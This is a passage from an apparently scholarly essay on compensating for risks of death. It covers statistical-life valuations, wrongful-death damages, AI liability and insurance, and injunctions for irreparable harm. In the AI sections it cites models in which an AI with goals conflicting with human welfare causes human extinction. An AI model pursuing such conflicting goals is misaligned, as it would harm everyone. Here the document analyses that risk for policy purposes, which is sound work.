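Suppose an activity will kill a person with probability *p*. The person has wealth *w* and receives a payment *c* for bearing the risk. Let u(w) be the utility of living with wealth *w*, set the utility of being dead at 0, and assume that the person has nobody to leave money to. The payment exactly compensates for the risk if:

(1 − p) × u(w + c) = u(w)

The left side is the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of living with the extra money. The right side is the value of living without the risk or the payment.

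If money can improve a life only so far, so that utility approaches an upper bound B but never reaches it, the left side is always less than (1 − p) × B. No payment is then enough once *p* reaches 1 − u(w)/B, because (1 − p) × B is then no greater than u(w). For someone whose life is already 80% as good as money could ever make it, u(w) is 0.8B, and no payment is enough for a risk of death of 20% or more.

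The table shows how the payment grows for a person with $2 million if the utility of wealth *x* is B × x/(x + $500,000), which gives 0.8B at $2 million.

| Risk of death | Payment needed | Payment divided by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| 1% | $105,000 | $10.5 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $20 million |
| 15% | $6 million | $40 million |
| 19% | $38 million | $200 million |
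| 20% or more | No sum is enough | – |

For risks of death up to about 1%, the payment a person requires to accept the risk is nearly proportional to it, so a single value of a statistical life works well. Beyond that, the payment rises much faster than the risk, until no finite amount is enough. The same person can therefore consistently accept $100 for a tiny risk and refuse any amount for a large one. Linnerooth likewise concludes that valuing deaths through payments for risk is legitimate only when the risks are small.

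The 20% limit depends on utility having an upper bound and on dying having a value of 0. Without the bound, some payment would cover any risk short of certain death. If utility were the square root of wealth, for example, this person would accept a 90% chance of dying in return for $198 million. Few people would accept that, which is some reason to think there is a bound. The economist Michael Jones-Lee objected to Broome that people also care about what they leave to their families. If a large enough legacy could raise the value of dying from 0 to almost 0.3B, the limit would rise from 20% to about 29%. Money could make up for certain death only if a legacy could be worth as much to this person as the life they gave up.

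### Weighing deaths without compensating for them

Payments for small risks may still help officials decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. In his lecture *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability. Exposing 10,000 similar people to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is then as bad as exposing one of them to certain death. In 1978 he called valuations based on such risks worthless where deaths were concerned. He now thinks they contain useful information, provided officials allow for how much money is worth to different people, such as the rich and the poor.

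An official could therefore take the $10 million figure from small risks and apply it to every death, whether or not anyone knows who the victim will be. A thousand deaths would then count a thousand times as much as one, which avoids the absurd ranking that Mishan's method produced. Simply adding up the payments would not weigh deaths equally. According to the table, ten people who each face a 10% risk would need $20 million between them, while 100,000 people who each face a 1-in-100,000 risk would need only $10 million, although one death is expected in each group. Broome agrees that spreading a risk widely is better than concentrating it on a few people, but his reason is fairness, which he thinks officials should consider separately from how much good a project does.

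This method adds a victim's loss to other people's gains and counts a project as worthwhile if the total is positive. That is a sensible way to compare projects, but it doesn't compensate anyone who dies. Someone who thought Jeb had a complaint when the airline refused to pay for his arm will think he has a stronger one if its planes kill him, and the passengers' benefit, however large, doesn't remove that complaint. Several writers have proposed other ways to respond to deaths that nobody can compensate.

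### Damages based on reasonable care

Courts have to award some sum after a wrongful death even though no sum is adequate. Under the old common law, the right to sue ended when the victim died, so a defendant often owed less for killing someone than for injuring them. American states have since passed laws that let relatives claim damages, but juries receive little guidance on how much to award. *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (Cooter, 2003) quotes Massachusetts instructions that tell jurors to rely on their common sense and conscience.

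Cooter proposes a formula based on the Hand Rule, a test of negligence named after an American judge. Under this rule, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that harm. Courts normally use the rule to decide how much care someone should have taken. He would start from a precaution that most people agree is reasonable and work backwards to the damages:

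Damages = cost of the precaution ÷ reduction in the probability of death

If a reasonable person would spend $100 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, dividing $100 by that reduction gives damages of $1 million. Suppose a company could reduce a customer's risk by the same amount with an $80 guard. With damages of $1 million, the guard saves the company $100 in expected payments, so it will buy one. With damages of $300,000, the guard saves only $30, and a company that cares only about money will not buy it. In a small sample of 28 successful motor-accident cases that included a wrongful death claim, the median award was about $927,000. Cooter compares awards like this with values of a statistical life, which were then several million dollars, and concludes that damages for fatal car accidents should rise substantially.

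Ayal, in *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, asks why a risk to a child's life should have a price if the life itself has none. The calculation above gives a partial answer. A parent whose child dies can still spend money, but if no amount could make their life as good as it is now, they may accept payment for a very small risk and still refuse any sum for a large one. Ayal's stronger objection to the figures is that people often misjudge small risks, and because many of them make the same mistakes, averaging their choices doesn't remove the error. For example, more people insure their homes after a well-publicised earthquake, although the danger is no greater than before. Ayal also points out that a court cannot use one equation to find both the right level of care and the right damages, because it has to know what care is reasonable before it can apply the formula.

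The formula gives companies a good reason to be careful, but the money goes to the victim's heirs. The economist Kip Viscusi objects that it would give heirs more insurance than they would choose to buy. Few parents insure a child's life for a large sum, because the death would not increase their need for money. These damages are best understood as a charge for creating danger, and they work only if the company can pay them and somebody survives to claim them.

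### A worse harm and a smaller debt

The old rule that made killing cheaper than injuring is one case of a more general problem. Smilansky argues in *A Difficulty Concerning Compensation* (2013) that people who wrongfully harm others owe more compensation as the harm gets worse, but only up to a point. If the harm is so bad that compensation can do little for the victim, they owe less and may eventually owe nothing. He calls this "morally absurd but, I claim, true".

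Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, gives an example in which Jones wrongfully breaks Smith's finger. Jones must compensate Smith for his medical bills, pain and lost wages. If Jones kills Smith instead, he cannot compensate him, and nobody has a duty to do what is impossible. Jones may owe something to Smith's family, but Smith might not have one. Jones therefore seems to have escaped the duty to compensate by doing something far worse.

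Karhu replies that Jones owes something to the world as well as to Smith. Anyone who wrongfully makes the world worse should restore the value they removed. Compensating the victim also restores that value, but the duty to the victim is separate, so Jones cannot break Smith's finger and then give the compensation money to charity instead. If full compensation is impossible, Jones must do good elsewhere in proportion to the part of the harm he cannot make up for. He might have to spend several years volunteering to help poor people, for example. It would not matter if he enjoyed the work, because the duty is to do good, not to suffer.

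One objection to requiring killers to save someone else's life is that it lets rich killers off too easily, since a charity may be able to save a life for a few thousand pounds. Karhu answers that saving lives is so cheap only because the world is unfair, and that ordinary compensation is also easier for the rich. But some absurdity remains. Suppose Smith is a pianist who would lose £20,000 in fees if Jones broke his finger, while Jones could save a stranger's life for £4,000. Killing Smith would give Jones a duty to do much more good than breaking his finger would, but fulfilling that duty would cost less.

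The proposal also applies only after someone has acted wrongly. If an airline takes every reasonable precaution and its debris kills Jeb anyway, it may have done nothing wrong and so owe nothing under this principle. If it was wrong to fly over him, a donation that saves another life is a way to make amends, but planning to donate does not make the flight permissible. Karhu's duty therefore improves on Smilansky's conclusion, but it cannot take the place of compensation in justifying the imposition of a risk.

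### Precautions before anyone dies

Money can't put right death or permanent disability, so the terms on which people impose such risks must be acceptable from the start to those who bear them. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, discusses a 1910 Minnesota case in which a ship stayed tied to someone else's dock during a storm and damaged it. The court allowed this but made the shipowner pay. Keating thinks that was right because this damage, by contrast, could be repaired with money, so the owner could save the ship first and pay later.

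He distinguishes three standards of precaution in American law. The weakest requires a precaution only if it prevents more harm than it costs. The feasibility standard requires people to reduce significant risks as far as they can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity. The safety standard requires them to remove every significant risk of devastating injury, whatever it costs. If we value a statistical life at $10 million, the weakest standard would not require cotton mills to spend $30 million to prevent one death. The feasibility standard would, if the risk was significant and the mills could afford it.

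Keating defends the stricter standards by arguing that serious injury and death destroy people's ability to pursue any aims at all, while most benefits do much less for them. Only something of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of such harm. He uses T. M. Scanlon's example of a television technician trapped under equipment, in agony and in danger of dying, during a match that tens of millions of people are watching. Rescuing the technician means interrupting the broadcast for half an hour, but no number of disappointed viewers would justify leaving the technician there.

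This explains much better than infinite value does why people should take extra care over deaths. It doesn't forbid every risk, because nobody could farm, build or travel without some risk. Keating accepts that the remaining background risks will certainly kill some people. But considering only whether each person's risk is significant can leave many deaths uncounted. In one of Broome's cases, people ignore a risk of one in ten million, so a country of fifty million could kill five of its people at random and count their deaths as nothing. The safety standard would have the same result if officials treated that risk as insignificant.

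Giving priority to those who face the highest risks can also lead to deaths. Linnerooth describes a power station that can afford either to clean its smoke, which poses a small risk to many neighbours, or to protect its workers, who each face a larger risk. Cleaning the smoke would save more years of life. Each worker has a stronger claim than any one neighbour, but lives are at stake in both groups, so the special importance of avoiding death is not enough to settle which group to protect. Keating's argument is more persuasive when safety competes with a cheaper product or a better match than when it competes with somebody else's safety.

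### Forbidding foreseeable deaths

Endörfer goes further for people like Jeb. He holds that an activity should not go ahead if it is almost certain to cause someone harm that no payment can make up for, unless banning it would impose burdens of similar weight. He accepts that this would rule out air travel if falling debris was expected to kill people under the flight path and no passenger would lose anything comparable from a ban. He suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over residential areas, and governments should refuse building permits until they can expect no worker to die on the site.

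Ambulances are different because slowing them down also kills people. Suppose one person is expected to be killed by a speeding ambulance, but two patients would die if ambulances obeyed the traffic rules. The strongest objection on each side is that someone would die. Endörfer would let the second patient's life break the tie, so ambulances may speed in this case, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. Some contractualists reject this tie-breaking argument because it comes close to adding up different people's losses, which their theory is supposed to avoid.

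The ban matches the judgement that nobody should die for other people's minor convenience, but it depends heavily on what counts as a single activity. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, someone will almost certainly die. If those people are divided equally among a hundred districts, each with its own airline, each airline has only about a 9.5% chance of killing anyone. Endörfer's view might then allow each airline to discount the deaths by their improbability, although the expected total is still about ten deaths. He could treat all the flights as one practice, but then all of a country's road traffic would also be one practice, and the ban would cover much of ordinary life.

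How much Endörfer's view would forbid depends on what people would do instead. If grounding the planes sent passengers onto the roads and twenty more of them died there, the ambulance argument would favour the flights, even with ten expected deaths on the ground. Endörfer's example excludes this by assuming that passengers would lose nothing comparable to a life. Where a ban would itself cause deaths, applying his view requires the same estimates of deaths on each side that a planner would use, and the view may permit the flights that kill Jeb even though he gets nothing in return.

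## When no one survives to pay or be paid

If the airline's debris kills Jeb, the airline can still pay his family, and they can use the money. A larger disaster can make even this impossible, because compensation needs a living claimant, someone with enough money to pay, a court or insurer to arrange the payment, and goods worth having when the money arrives.

| Disaster | Claimant | Payer | Court or insurer | Goods worth having |
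|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Family, but not the victim | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A ruined region | Many survivors | Often only the state | Mostly outside the region | Yes, from elsewhere |
| Worldwide collapse | Some survivors | Probably none | Probably none | Food and shelter, but not money |
| Extinction | None | None | None | None |

Insurers may withdraw long before a whole region is in ruins. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which grounded commercial flights and halted major building projects.

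### What an insolvent company expects to pay

As disasters grow, the party liable for them often runs out of money before there is no one left to compensate. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only $10 million. A $30 million safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth buying for society, but a company that cares only about money would not buy it.

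The company also has little reason to make a disaster smaller. A measure that reduced the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion would spare the public $80 million on average but save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per statistical life, those deaths would amount to $10 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has about $131 billion on hand. That is 1.3% of the $10 trillion, and the company has already committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

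The company expects to pay nothing for extinction, however likely it is. Its owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But the strength of that reason depends on how much they value their own lives and those of people they care about, which may be far less than the value of eight billion lives.

### Nuclear pools and state guarantees

American utilities faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), this helped bring about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators carry insurance and added government support for larger losses. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover. Commercial insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion more,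 and the government is responsible for the rest. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that nuclear liability schemes also hold the operator responsible without proof of fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake.

The pool could therefore cover a $10 billion accident that would bankrupt a single company. In a $100 billion accident, the private money would run out after about $13.5 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the Act limits liability to the most insurance the industry can obtain, so victims would depend on the government for the other $86.5 billion.

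Nuclear insurers inspect each site and adjust its premium, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that these adjustments correlate with independent safety ratings. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. An accident that does $1 trillion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so, like the insolvent company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse a large accident could get.

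Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI, in which the leading developers would own a mutual insurer and cover one another's catastrophic losses. The pool would be small, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A disaster caused by one of them would probably damage the others' businesses just when they had to contribute. The government could cover the remaining losses only if enough of the country survived to pay taxes.

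### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require the company to buy insurance for the full $10 billion. A fair premium would be at least $100 million, so the company would pay the whole expected cost of its activity. If the insurer could verify that the $30 million safeguard worked, it could cut the premium by more than $30 million, and the company would buy the safeguard.

This works only if somebody will sell the insurance; otherwise, a law that requires it amounts to a ban. Insurers can pool separate losses such as house fires, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues think AI policies with billions of dollars of cover are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. That may be optimistic, and Trout works for an AI insurance company.

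Catastrophe bonds are another source of funds. Investors put money into a trust and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs. Because the trust already holds the money, there is no doubt about whether the payer is solvent. But the bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

Compulsory insurance would give a company no reason to reduce the risk of extinction. An insurer could offer extinction cover for free and never lose money, because nobody would survive to make a claim.

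### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm linked to a catastrophic risk. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

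Suppose a company's system has a one in a million chance of killing a million people, which is an expected harm of $10 million if each life is valued at $10 million. The system also has a 5% chance of a related accident that does $20 million of damage. If that accident happens, the company owes $20 million in ordinary damages plus $200 million in punitive damages, which is $10 million divided by 5%. Its expected payment is therefore $11 million, equal to the expected harm from both dangers.

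The court needs an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. If the chance was one in 10,000 rather than one in a million, the punitive damages rise to $20 billion, and the company with $1 billion in assets is insolvent again. It expects to pay at most $50 million for an expected harm of about $1 billion.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger alone. Suppose a software patch reduces the chance of the $20 million accident from 5% to 1% but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The expected harm falls only from $11 million to $10.2 million, but if the court does not adjust the damages, the company's expected payment falls to $2.2 million. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants the formula to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the catastrophic risk.

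Some catastrophes may have no near misses, just as the fishery does not fail until the dock has closed most of its channels. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly in such cases. Even when his scheme works, it does not compensate the people the catastrophe would kill. Like the damages Cooter proposed for wrongful deaths, the payment is a charge for creating danger, and it benefits those people only if it makes the company more careful.

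### AI liability and insurance in 2026

American policy currently relies heavily on ordinary liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents settle whether a developer or its customer is responsible when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful developers have to be.

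Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push in Congress to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports on a draft that would impose a duty of care and let the government stop unsafe models. At the state level, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

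Making lawsuits easier and imposing a duty of care increase what a company may owe but not what it can pay, so these measures should improve precautions against moderate harms more than against the largest ones. A power to block a model avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's ability to pay after a disaster.

Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, finds that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to help create a robust American market for AI insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that losses from a catastrophic incident could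 exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can demand a lower share price to allow for uninsured losses, but they have much less reason to do so for extinction, because they would not survive to benefit from the lower price.

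### Losses that markets could cover

Financial markets can give people some protection against very large losses if those people survive. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy richer but displaces ordinary households. In the main example, total consumption rises by 50% while the households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less than before. They can partly protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies, because a holding that paid $10 a year before the leap would pay about $32 afterwards.

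The protection is only partial, because founders and other private owners hold much of the AI capital, and some of the companies that will benefit do not exist yet. But the wealth still exists, and a government could tax it. In a more extreme example, total consumption grows tenfold while household consumption halves. Chen calculates that a 30% tax on what the AI owners consume would leave households with 3.5 times what they had before the leap, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted.

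Shares offer no protection against extinction. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, investors in the model value AI shares at 26.5 times their yearly dividends, about twice the figure for other shares. If one leap in five causes extinction, they value AI shares at 20.5 times dividends. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in a preface that one result, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The contrast between displacement and extinction does not depend on that result.

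### What society would pay to avoid extinction

People cannot insure themselves against extinction, but they can pay to make it less likely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a planner who acts for everyone and must decide whether to build AI that takes over economic decisions. If all goes well, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies at once. Under the assumptions Growiec and Prettner consider most realistic, the planner should build the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

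The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for an individual's risk of death, with faster growth in place of a cash payment. Money can again improve life only up to a limit, and the published figures imply that people today are already about 99.5% of the way to that limit. Even unlimited wealth would justify only about a 0.36% risk of extinction. If there were no limit and every doubling of consumption improved life by the same amount, the planner would accept a 45% risk.

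The 0.28% figure is fragile because it also depends on the starting level of consumption, which Growiec and Prettner measure as a multiple of what people need to survive. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000, which is hard to believe. With a multiple of 50, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 9%.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what society should pay depend less on their assumptions. They assume no upper limit to utility, which they regard as the conservative choice. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a starting multiple of 50, the figure would still be about 75%. These sacrifices are easier to imagine in an economy that grows by 30% a year, because consumption would return to its original level after about eight years even with the 87.5% cut. But with growth of 5%, their own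 figure is still 71%. This supports their conclusion that society should spend much more on making AI safe, although the estimates don't show which safety measures would work.

### Does anyone still have a complaint?

Money spent in this way prevents deaths but compensates nobody for being at risk. The people alive today can object now to a risk that would kill them, whether or not the disaster ever happens, just as Jeb can complain before his plane takes off that the airline is endangering his life. They would still have a reason to claim compensation even if extinction left them unable to enforce the claim. If no compensation were needed when nobody was left to complain, an airline that killed Jeb and all his relatives would have less to answer for than one that killed only Jeb. Whether extinction would also be bad because of the people who would then never live depends on the value of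 humanity's future.

An act is not wrong merely because nobody could pay compensation for its worst result, though it would be if people could impose risks only with a guarantee of full compensation. As Broome argued, projects that cause ordinary deaths are not wrong merely because those deaths cannot be adequately compensated. For each person who dies, extinction is no harder to compensate than an ordinary death. A ban on risking extinction would also forbid every option, as would any ban on risking ruin.

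Extinction also ends everything survivors usually do after a death. After a fatal plane crash, for example, people support the victims' families, punish carelessness and make later flights safer, and airlines are more careful because they expect this response. When no one would be left to respond, other people have a stronger reason to insist on checking the danger in advance instead of leaving the judgement to whoever expects to profit.

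Endörfer's rule against foreseeable deaths is not much help in deciding which risks to allow. Suppose two activities each expose eight billion people to a one in a million risk of death. In the first, the risks are independent, so about 8,000 people will die. Endörfer would forbid this activity unless a ban imposed burdens of similar weight. In the second, either everyone dies or nobody does. Almost certainly nobody will die, so no death counts as foreseeable, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. The rule therefore protects people better against scattered deaths than against extinction, which seems backwards.

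### Payment in advance

People paid in advance can at least use the money. Endörfer thought it callous to give Jeb a dollar beforehand and then refuse to help him after he lost his arm. That objection holds only if somebody could still help, so it doesn't apply to extinction.

In the earlier example, a person with $2 million needed $100 to accept a one in 100,000 risk of death. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $800 billion, about six times what Anthropic has on hand. Most people are much poorer and would probably accept less, but it seems unfair to treat a danger as cheaper because it threatens the poor.

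The $100 also covered a risk to only one person. People may accept a larger risk if they can leave money to their family, but that money is worthless if their family dies too. Growiec and Prettner make the related point that people may accept a risk of their own death more readily than humanity should accept a risk of extinction, because survivors' children can replace those who die.

The source of the money also matters. If a government taxes everyone to pay everyone for bearing a risk, people are no better off on average. Payment in advance can compensate them only if the risky activity has already produced new benefits that are widely shared. People who die in ten years gain nothing from an AI company's promise of cures in twenty. Even a generous payment would not answer every complaint, because some people would refuse any sum and young children cannot agree to one.

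### Making amends beforehand

Extinction also ends the duty Karhu proposed for killers, to make amends by doing good elsewhere, because no wrongdoer is left alive to do good and nobody is left to help. Smilansky's absurd result, that people can owe less for doing something worse, therefore returns in its most extreme form, since those who cause the worst possible harm owe no amends.

A company could try to make up for the harm in advance. Suppose its work adds a 1% risk of extinction, and it spends a fortune on preventing malaria deaths. That would be a real benefit, but if extinction occurred, the people it had saved would die with everyone else. Reducing some other extinction risk by the same amount would offset the harm better, because everyone's chance of survival would stay the same.

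Natural dangers are too small for their removal to offset a risk of that size. Even at Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound of one in 14,000 a year, the company would have to remove all of them for about 140 years to offset its 1% risk. Reducing dangers that people have created, such as engineered pandemics, may offset more. But a company that can reduce those dangers could usually do so without creating a new one.

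## Irreparable harm as a reason for courts to act early

Damages are of little use when the defendant cannot pay them or money would not help the victim. Judges can sometimes do better by acting before the harm occurs. Lawyers call an injury irreparable if a later award of money, or another final remedy, would not adequately repair it. The threat of such an injury is one of the main reasons for a court to restrain someone before a trial decides who is right.

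Trials are slow, and a defendant can use the delay to make the eventual judgment worthless. If a company publishes a rival's trade secret while the case is under way, no later order can make it secret again. A preliminary injunction is an order that binds a party until judgment. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) describes its primary function as protecting the remedies that the court may need at the end. The judge waits for the trial much as the port authority waits for the biologists' study.

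### The American test

In 2007, environmental groups sued to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off southern California, in waters that contain at least 37 species of marine mammals. They argued that sonar could cause permanent hearing loss and decompression sickness in whales, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. The lower courts ordered the Navy, among other things, to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

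In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, Chief Justice Roberts (2008) rejected that restriction and set out the four-part test that federal courts now use. Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court thought this too lenient for an extraordinary remedy and required the harm to be likely, though it did not say how likely. The stricter standard did not decide the case, because the trial judge had found irreparable harm almost certain. The Navy won because five justices thought sending a poorly trained antisubmarine force to sea would be worse than injuring an unknown number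 of whales and dolphins. A court can therefore refuse to prevent an irreparable harm if an injunction would cause a more serious one.

A test that requires harm to be "likely" works badly when the harm is improbable but enormous. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment with a 1% chance of releasing a germ that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the release is unlikely, so a judge who applied the test literally would have to let the experiment go ahead. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, wanted a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm. That would help the laboratory's neighbours only if their legal case was very strong. Lynch (2023), in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, criticises a few appeals courts for reading parts of the *Winter* opinion so strictly that they overturned decades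 of their own precedent.

### Lost profits and a lost habitat

Plaintiffs who are likely to win can still fail the test if money would repair their loss. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Samsung Bioepis Co. Ltd*, Judge Krause (2026) upheld a trial judge's refusal to grant an order in such a case. Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company that had earned over $70 billion from the drug Stelara, let Samsung Bioepis sell a cheaper version. Samsung Bioepis then licensed a subsidiary of the healthcare conglomerate Cigna to sell that version under the subsidiary's own label. The trial judge thought Janssen would probably prove a breach of contract.

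Janssen's expert warned that Cigna, which controls about 23% of the American prescription market, would steer patients to its own product. Humira, a similar drug, had lost 31% of its market share after conglomerates steered patients this way. Samsung's expert replied that such losses were measurable, and the trial judge agreed. If anything, the Humira figure supports Samsung, since it shows that such losses can be measured. In an earlier case about heartburn medicine, the same appeals court had upheld an order protecting a company's market share, partly because customers were loyal to particular brands and remedies after trial would not have been enough.

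The contrast is sharper when one of the losses is not commercial. Suppose a company has doubtful planning permission for a quarry on a heath and wants to start digging before the trial. The guesthouse next door expects to lose £80,000 in bookings. A wildlife trust wants to save the region's last colony of sand lizards, which lives on the heath. Both sue, with equally good legal arguments. The guesthouse can work out its losses from its accounts and collect the money after winning, so it should not get an order now. The trust might win damages too, but they would not bring back the colony, and a final order against digging would come too late to protect it.

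The guesthouse's request would fail even if it stood to lose £8 million, as long as the company could pay. But if the company was likely to be bankrupt by the end of the trial, the lost bookings would be irreparable too. Money can be unrecoverable for other reasons. Brooks (2023) discusses a case from January 2022 in which states and employers challenged a federal vaccine-or-test rule and complained of billions of dollars in compliance costs that they could never get back.

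A defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by guaranteeing payment. Bray describes a "no-injunction bond", which sets money aside to cover the plaintiff's losses if the plaintiff wins. Such a bond would fully address the concern about the guesthouse, just as guaranteed compensation addressed Jeb's complaint about his arm, but it would not help the lizards.

A judge can accept all this without thinking that permanence makes a loss worse. If the guesthouse gets its £80,000 back, it has lost almost nothing, whereas the heath is still gone. Judges who act early only for irreparable harm are subtracting from each loss the part that a later judgment would repair. This agrees with the argument from option value that a correct estimate needs no extra penalty for irreversibility.

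### Is the rule dead?

Judges have traditionally said that they will also refuse a final injunction, which is issued after the plaintiff has won, if damages would be an adequate remedy. Laycock (1990) argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that this rule no longer had any real effect. In a book of the same title, he surveys more than 1,400 cases and finds that the rule almost never changes the result. When judges refuse an injunction, their real reasons concern the interests of the defendant or the legal system, such as the undue hardship an order would impose. A winning plaintiff could usually choose an injunction over damages, and so be protected by a property rule instead of a liability rule.

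Irreparable harm still matters before trial, when the judge must choose between acting now and relying on whatever remedies will be available later. The defendant may have done nothing wrong, so the judge can sensibly demand a better reason for restraining them than after trial, when the plaintiff has proved their case and the choice is between an injunction and damages.

The Supreme Court revived the irreparable injury rule for final injunctions, at least formally, in a patent case. The appeals court for patents had a general rule of granting an injunction to any patent holder who won, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Justice Thomas (2006), in *eBay Inc. v. Mercexchange, L.L.C*, rejected that general rule for a unanimous court. Winning plaintiffs must show that they have suffered an irreparable injury, that damages are inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction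 and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, notes that most scholars consider the first two requirements the same, so the rule that Laycock had pronounced dead now makes up half of the test. The Court called the test traditional, but specialists had never heard of it. By April 2015, federal courts had cited the decision in 1,747 opinions and state courts in 14.

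Its practical effect depends on the field. In *Withholding Injunctions in Copyright Cases*, Samuelson (2022) describes it as transformative for intellectual property. Brooks accepts that it slightly weakened Laycock's claim about federal courts, but reports few differences in outcomes outside patent law. Laycock's thesis therefore still seems broadly right about final injunctions in other fields.

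### Weighing two possible mistakes

A judge who rules before trial can make two mistakes: refusing an order to someone who turns out to deserve it, or imposing one on someone who turns out to be in the right. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed in 1978 that judges should minimise the irreparable loss they can expect from such mistakes. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers. The judge should grant the order if:

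P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to third parties counts toward whichever side it supports.

Suppose the wildlife trust has a 40% chance of winning, the judge considers destroying the heath as bad as losing £40 million, and a delay would cost the quarry company £10 million that it could never recover. Refusing the order has an expected loss of £16 million (0.4 × 40), and granting it has an expected loss of £6 million (0.6 × 10). The judge should stop the digging, even though the trust will probably lose. The order is justified whenever the trust's chance of winning is above 20%. Under *Winter*, by contrast, the trust might fail at the first step, because it is not likely to win.

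The company's losses also count only if nobody will compensate it for them. Federal rules normally require a plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction to provide a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. If the trust could provide a bond for £8 million, the company's irreparable loss would fall to £2 million, and a 5% chance of winning would be enough to justify an order. For the guesthouse, Hp is zero as long as the company can pay, so an order would not be justified however likely the plaintiff was to win.

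Posner offered the formula as a guide to the familiar factors and did not mean to force judges to use numbers. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, still thinks later decisions of Posner's court show that quantification causes many problems. Laycock, whom Bray quotes, finds the formula helpful because it shows how the factors relate, but objects that each symbol stands for a range of possible developments rather than a single value. A judge can more realistically ask whether a harm is severe or slight, and whether anyone could repair it later.

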